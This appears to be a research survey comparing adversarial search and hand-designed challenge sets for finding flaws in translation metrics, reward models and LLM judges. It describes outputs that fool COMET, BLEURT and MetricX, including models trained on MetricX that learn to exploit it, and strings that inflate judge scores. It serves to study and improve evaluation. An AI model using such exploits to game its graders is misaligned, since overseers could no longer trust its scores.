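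$$\bigl|\,[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)]-[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\,\bigr|$$

and had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, decide which response was better. This took 450 judgments.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge on 91.6 percent of its pairs and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on only 24.9 percent, although the second model does much better on the benchmark RewardBench 2. These percentages compare the models only with each other. On each pair, two models disagree about which response is better, so one must be right and the other wrong, and the ten percentages average almost exactly 50. A model with 24.9 percent may therefore still be right on most ordinary pairs. The judge is itself a language model, so any bias it shares with some of the reward models would raise their percentages.

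How well a model does depends heavily on which texts the search includes. The model that won Luo and colleagues' comparison was tested on ordinary responses from language models, which rarely repeat the prompt. Bukharin and colleagues' adversary fooled the same model every time with responses that repeated the prompt.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses the same principle to reduce the amount of human evaluation needed. It chooses the instructions that best separate two language models, and people then compare the responses. The instructions must be diverse, because the largest disagreements might otherwise all come from the same weakness. Every version of this approach, like Bukharin and colleagues' adversary, misses the errors that both metrics share.

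### Whether unnatural strings matter

If a punctuation mark scores above every real summary, that one example shows that a high BERTScore does not guarantee a good text. Finding more such examples would not show how often BERTScore misjudges the summaries people want to compare, because the search chose the texts for their scores.

Whether the flaw does any harm depends on where the scored texts come from. Suppose a translation model produces some high-scoring string with a probability of $10^{-12}$. If we drew pools of 1,000 samples from the model, about one in a billion such pools would contain the string. A training run that optimizes the metric and draws 8,000 samples per round would almost certainly never see it either. Mu and Lim's symbols are therefore probably harmless in these uses. The hotel review was different because the translation model could already write something similar.

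A person can submit any string. Raina and colleagues mention students who want better marks and developers who want a higher benchmark ranking. In such cases, even an unnatural string can do harm, and a phrase that works on most texts is more harmful than one that works on a single text, because people can share it.

An unnatural string can also be the extreme form of a bias that affects ordinary text. A reward model that scores common words highly will push a chatbot towards bland answers, as Christian and colleagues suggest, even if nobody submits a strange string. A judge that gives higher scores for evaluative words might also overrate a response that describes itself as thorough. These effects are guesses until someone measures them in normal outputs, but people might not have thought of them without the search.

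Few of these searches were designed to find errors in fluent text, though those errors probably matter most for translation. A filter that rejects runs of symbols would stop Mu and Lim's attack, but it would still accept the translation in which Green leaves the band in the wrong year.

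## Search compared with hand-designed error tests

COMET passes hand-designed tests for wrong numbers almost every time, yet searches with COMET return many translations with wrong numbers. Both results are sound, and they differ because the tests and the searches compare the translation with the wrong number to different alternatives.

### Why COMET passed one test and failed the other

Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, tested metrics on Chinese–English news with two human translations of each sentence. They used one translation as the reference, damaged a copy of the other, and compared each metric's scores for the damaged and undamaged versions. The 14,080 cases covered nine kinds of damage, including a changed number, an antonym, a missing word and a missing sentence. For each kind, they reported a version of Kendall's $\tau$ in which 1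 means the undamaged version always scored higher and 0 is no better than chance. They apparently counted ties as failures, because a lexical metric that ignores capital letters got −1 for lowercased text.

On numbers, the COMET version trained on MQM got 0.993, meaning it ranked 99.65 percent of the pairs correctly. chrF got 0.899 and a sentence-level BLEU got 0.715. The order was reversed in the search by Amrhein and Sennrich, where BLEU selected the fewest wrong numbers, chrF++ slightly more, and this version of COMET by far the most.

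Ties may explain some of the reversal. If the reference has "sixty-five" where the translation has "65", BLEU already finds no match, so changing the number leaves the score unchanged. The language pairs also differ, but neither point explains how COMET could rank almost every pair of translations correctly and still select so many wrong numbers.

The size of the penalty does explain it. In the WMT test, the two translations differ only in the number, so even a tiny penalty ranks them correctly. Candidates in a pool also differ in wording. Suppose that differences in wording change the gap between two scores by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a wrong number lowers a score by $p$. The candidate with the wrong number then scores higher with probability $\Phi(-p/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

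For the 2020 version of COMET, changing a number lowered a translation's score by 0.037 on average. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.14. A translation with a wrong number would therefore outscore a correct one about 40 percent of the time. Changing a noun lowered the score by 0.232, so a translation with a wrong noun would outscore a correct one only about 5 percent of the time. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, as in the WMT test, the correct translation nearly always scores higher in both cases.

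Another test by Freitag, Rei and colleagues supports this explanation. They collected 177 pairs of English–German system outputs in which professional translators had found a reversed negation or sentiment in only one of the two. COMET scored the output without the reversal higher in 117 pairs, or 66 percent. COMET had ranked 99.8 percent of pairs correctly when the error was an antonym inserted into a human translation. Even the best metric on the real outputs, TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, ranked only 75 percent of the pairs correctly.

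The two tests are not perfectly comparable. The real outputs came from toxic Wikipedia comments, and an output that doesn't reverse the meaning could have other serious faults, so a few of COMET's 60 failures may be defensible. Still, a translation that reverses the meaning should usually score lower than one that doesn't.

### What hand-designed tests can measure

In a hand-designed test, the researcher inserts an error into a text and so knows which version should score lower. If the two versions differ in only one respect, that difference must have caused any change in the score. The test also gives separate results for each type of error, and every metric can score the same examples.

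WMT organises this work as a contest, the *Challenge Sets Subtask*, in which participants known as breakers submit examples that they expect to be difficult. Each example has a source, a good translation, an incorrect one, a reference and a label for the phenomenon. The metrics' developers then score the examples, and the breakers analyse the results. One large collection, *ACES* (2023), covers 68 phenomena, from changed characters to errors that require world knowledge to recognise. It includes both automatically generated and handwritten examples. *DEMETR* (2022) is another diagnostic set for translation metrics.

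A test that records only which translation scores higher will not detect when a metric penalises an error too little. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, therefore also measured how much people would change their scores. They wrote 34 templates for damaging text in six tasks, including translation, summarisation and dialogue. Most templates target a single criterion, such as fluency or factual correctness. One changes "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". Others make harmless changes that should not affect the score, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty".

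For each kind of change to a text, one study compared how much human scores changed with how much the scores from 25 metrics changed. Many of the metrics disagreed with people even about simple changes. This comparison could reveal that a metric penalises wrong numbers too little, even when it ranks every pair of original and changed texts correctly. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that the method is model-agnostic, so it also works for metrics whose internals are secret.

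Amrhein and Sennrich tested the same metrics with both a search and controlled edits. For the edits, they compared the penalty for a wrong number with the penalty for a changed noun instead of using human scores. Both methods showed that COMET penalises wrong numbers too little. The conflict with the WMT result therefore comes from whether a test counts correct rankings or measures penalties, and a hand-designed test can do either.

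Hand-designed tests also reveal unexpected failures. In the WMT test, COMET trained on MQM scored the complete translation higher than one with a missing sentence in only 41 of 88 cases, no better than chance, although it almost always penalised a missing word. Its reference-free version scored the complete translation higher in only 30 cases, while BLEURT did so in 84.

Both COMET versions also did poorly on translations with missing punctuation. Freitag, Rei and colleagues suspect that the metrics learned this from MQM, in which a minor punctuation error carries a very small penalty. MQM may also explain the poor results on missing sentences. The version used for training adds up the errors in a segment without dividing by its length, so a metric could learn that shorter translations tend to score better. This is only a guess, but comparing COMET before and after its MQM training would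 test it.

### Failures that both methods found

MSLC24 is a set of extreme cases, such as empty translations and copies of the source. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) added a class of unrelated sentences and used the set to compare existing metrics with its own, a language model that writes an analysis of the translation before scoring it. The table shows average scores for outputs that should all score close to the minimum, which is −25 for MetricX and 0 for the other metrics.

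| Output | COMET-22 | XCOMET | MetricX-24, no reference | Remedy-R 32B, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 57.0 | 73.8 | −7.34 | 0.0 |
| Copy of the source | 69.9 | 82.0 | −11.36 | 1.3 |
| Wrong language | 67.8 | 85.7 | −2.51 | 8.0 |
| Unrelated sentence | 45.2 | 20.3 | −24.25 | 3.5 |

The largest Remedy-R model did well, but the smallest gave copies of the source an average score of 90.4 when it had no reference. Writing an analysis before scoring is therefore not enough to prevent this failure.

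MetricX scored text in the wrong language as nearly perfect. This agrees with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a model trained on MetricX alone switched to the wrong language.

The evidence on copies of the source is less consistent. Liu and colleagues write that a QE metric gives a repeated source a perfect score and that training can lead a model to repeat its input. But in MSLC24, such copies averaged −11.36 on MetricX, far from perfect. The average may combine languages with different scores, since Liu and colleagues saw these failures in certain translation directions.

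COMET's penalty for the same error can differ greatly between language directions. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced a translation with the untranslated source, the score fell by 1.45 for English–German but only 0.59 for German–English. An average over directions would hide this difference, but a training run can exploit the direction with the weakest penalty.

One failure from training on MetricX was a translation that supplied its own reference. The MSLC24 classes that Tan and colleagues list do not include it. To design a test for it, someone would have had to think about how MetricX joins its inputs.

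Conversely, a hand-designed test can find errors anywhere in the ranking, including those that search is likely to miss because it mainly finds errors at the top. For example, empty translations score −7.34 on MetricX, which is far too high. An ordinary good translation scores higher still, so a search for the maximum would not return an empty one. The error can still matter when a researcher compares systems that sometimes return nothing.

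### When the two methods favour different metrics

*GAATME* (Jon and Bojar, 2024) used a genetic algorithm to search for bad Czech–English translations. For each source, the algorithm started with 40 outputs of a translation model, then repeatedly spliced them together and added, removed or replaced words. New words came from the human reference and a large English word list. The algorithm kept the texts that scored highest against the reference.

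They read 50 of the resulting translations for each metric and counted those that scored higher than the original machine translation but contained a serious new error. The last column below gives this share, and the other columns give $\tau$ from the WMT test.

| Metric | Different number | Antonym | Missing sentence | Searches that fooled the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.909 | 78% |
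| COMET | 0.993 | 0.996 | −0.068 | 26% |
| chrF | 0.899 | 0.887 | 0.523 | 78% |
| BLEU | 0.715 | 0.792 | 0.409 | 70% |

BLEURT-20 did well on all nine kinds of hand-designed error, scoring no lower than 0.909, but the search fooled it as often as it fooled chrF. COMET did badly on one of the designed tests but was much more robust to the search, so the two methods rank these metrics differently. The comparison is imperfect because the language pairs differ and the COMET versions are from 2021 and 2022, though the BLEURT version is the same throughout.

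BLEURT probably got these results because the designed errors leave most of the sentence intact. Its worst failures are texts that share almost nothing with the reference. In one of Jon and Bojar's examples, a sentence about a hockey player's return became a string of rare and foreign words, and its BLEURT score rose from 0.57 to 0.85. BLEURT similarly overrates the hotel review, whatever the reference.

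### The trade-offs

People choose the errors in a designed test, so they can include dangerous ones that no available model makes, but not ones they have not imagined. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on BARTScore's probability of the reference given the translation, they found suffixes that could follow a correct translation without lowering its score. A test that adds a random word to a sentence would almost certainly miss these suffixes.

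The material available to a search limits which errors it can find. Jon and Bojar did not know that their word list contained foreign words, which appeared in many of the texts that BLEURT scored highly. A cleaner list would have led to different texts, just as a translation model trained on a corpus without hotel reviews would probably not have written one.

Search also requires an independent judgment of every output. Jon and Bojar checked two settings for each of seven metrics, which meant reading 700 translations. A designed test avoids this work if the inserted error is certain to make the translation worse, but that is not always certain. Dropping a random word may leave the meaning unchanged, and the WMT test counted lower-case letters and an extra space before a full stop as damage, though many readers would hardly care.

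Realism is a problem for both search and hand-designed tests. Translation systems rarely produce a flawless sentence with one wrong number, and they never produce most of the texts that Jon and Bojar's genetic algorithm finds. Samples from a translation model are more realistic, although they are worse than the outputs users normally see. The WMT test of reversed meanings used real outputs with a chosen type of error, but annotators had to find suitable examples, and this yielded only 177 pairs.

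Neither method shows how often an error affects ordinary evaluations. One of the WMT test sets draws on a collection with at least 20 sentences for each of 107 grammatical phenomena, however rare they are in normal text. A search likewise overrepresents the errors that raise scores most. To estimate the effect on a comparison of systems, a researcher must also know how often each system makes the error. Suppose two systems are identical except that one gets a number wrong in an extra 5 percent of sentences. With a penalty of 0.037 per wrong number, their COMET scores would differ by only 0.002. If COMET penalized wrong numbers as heavily as wrong nouns, the difference would be 0.012.

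Designed tests usually need much less computation. The 14,080 WMT cases need about 28,000 scores per metric. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with pools of 100 needs 10 million scores for 1,000 sentences, and Jon and Bojar's algorithm evaluates up to 300,000 candidates for one sentence. Jon and Bojar did not look for better settings because each run took so much computation. Designed tests can still take a lot of human work, especially if researchers write difficult examples by hand or collect human scores for every kind of error.

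A fixed test is also easy to repeat with a new metric, whereas a random search may return different errors each time. But developers can train a metric on the kind of error a fixed test contains. The developers of C-SPEC, a metric in the 2021 contest, trained it on translations with replaced words. C-SPEC scored 0.991 on inserted antonyms but only 0.333 on the real reversals of meaning, about the same as COMET.

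Both methods can miss some problems, such as a bad reference translation. In 2021, the original human translation of the Chinese–English TED talks averaged more than one major error per segment. Reference-based metrics that used it ranked only 42 percent of system pairs correctly on average, compared with 64 percent after the organisers bought a better translation. Neither inserting errors into a translation nor searching for high scores would have revealed the cause. The organisers found it because they had raters assess the references too.

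### Turning a discovery into a test

A search can supply the errors for a designed test, which then measures the penalty under controlled conditions. Amrhein and Sennrich worked through the whole procedure for numbers in COMET:

1. **Search.** They selected translations from the same pools with COMET and with lexical metrics.
2. **Inspect.** They read the selected translations and noticed wrong numbers that most of the other samples did not contain.
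3. **Name and count the error.** They confirmed that COMET selected more wrong numbers than BLEU or chrF++.
4. **Build a controlled test.** Besides the changed numbers and nouns, they included untranslated sources and unrelated sentences, which should lose far more.
5. **Measure the penalty.** An unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.28 in German–English and 1.56 in English–German, while a changed number lowered it by 0.037 on average. COMET could therefore penalise a bad translation heavily but hardly penalised a wrong number.
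6. **Repair and retest.** They retrained COMET on damaged translations and repeated both the controlled test and the search.

Repeating both the controlled test and the search with the retrained metric was important. In the controlled test, the retrained metric penalised several kinds of change to numbers and names more heavily than the same changes to nouns, although it still penalised a substituted digit less than a substituted letter. In the second search, the retrained metric's selections still contained more errors in numbers than BLEU's.

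The procedure lacks a good standard for how much a wrong number should lower the score. Changed nouns are a convenient comparison, but the seriousness of a wrong number varies with the text, since a wrong year may be trivial while a wrong dose may be fatal. Human scores like those Sai and colleagues collected would be a better target. Retesting with kinds of error absent from the retraining data would also help.

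The same approach could check whether MetricX treats a repeated translation as a reference. A researcher could score each of many translations alone, followed by a copy of itself, and followed by a different translation of the same source. If only the exact copy raised the score, the explanation would be much more convincing. The researcher could then add the examples to a standard test set.

Jon and Bojar automated part of this process by publishing their search results as test sets. Each entry contains the source, the original machine translation, the altered translation and the scores before and after the search. These sets are useful for testing a repaired version of the metric that the search targeted, but less suitable for comparing metrics. In most runs, the search subtracted a small multiple of several other metrics' scores, which favoured texts that those metrics scored badly, so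 those metrics will look robust on the resulting examples.

### Whether search is unbiased

Search doesn't require anyone to specify errors in advance, but it still depends on people's judgments about which outputs to read, which errors to count and which errors are serious. Amrhein and Sennrich counted wrong numbers and names, for which suitable programs already existed, but not the reversed meanings they also noticed. Their results therefore do not show that numbers and names are COMET's most common or most serious weaknesses.

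The search can also introduce a bias. When Jon and Bojar gave more weight to subtracting other metrics' scores in their search against COMET-22, the share of outputs with serious errors rose from 26 to 100 percent, but only 38 percent still scored higher than the original translation. The heavier weighting makes errors easier to find but steers the search away from errors that all the metrics miss.

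Independent searches that lead to the same weakness are better evidence. One of Jon and Bojar's examples for COMET-22 is a sentence about the clothes of Prince William and two younger princes. The search improved the awkward grammar but also changed the Duke of Cambridge to the Duke of Goldwyn and Prince George to Prince Alexander. The score rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Better wording again outweighed wrong names, even though the COMET version, language pair and search method were different. However, this is only one example, and Jon and Bojar already knew of Amrhein and Sennrich's findings.

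A less biased approach would be to mix random samples of translations selected by the metric and by ordinary decoding, then have translators mark every error without knowing which method selected each translation. This would reveal types of error that were more common among the metric's selections, even if nobody had suspected them. The MQM annotations in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, which recorded the category of each error, came close to this. But this approach needs many annotations, because an error that occurs in 1 percent of a metric's selections has about a 60 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 50.
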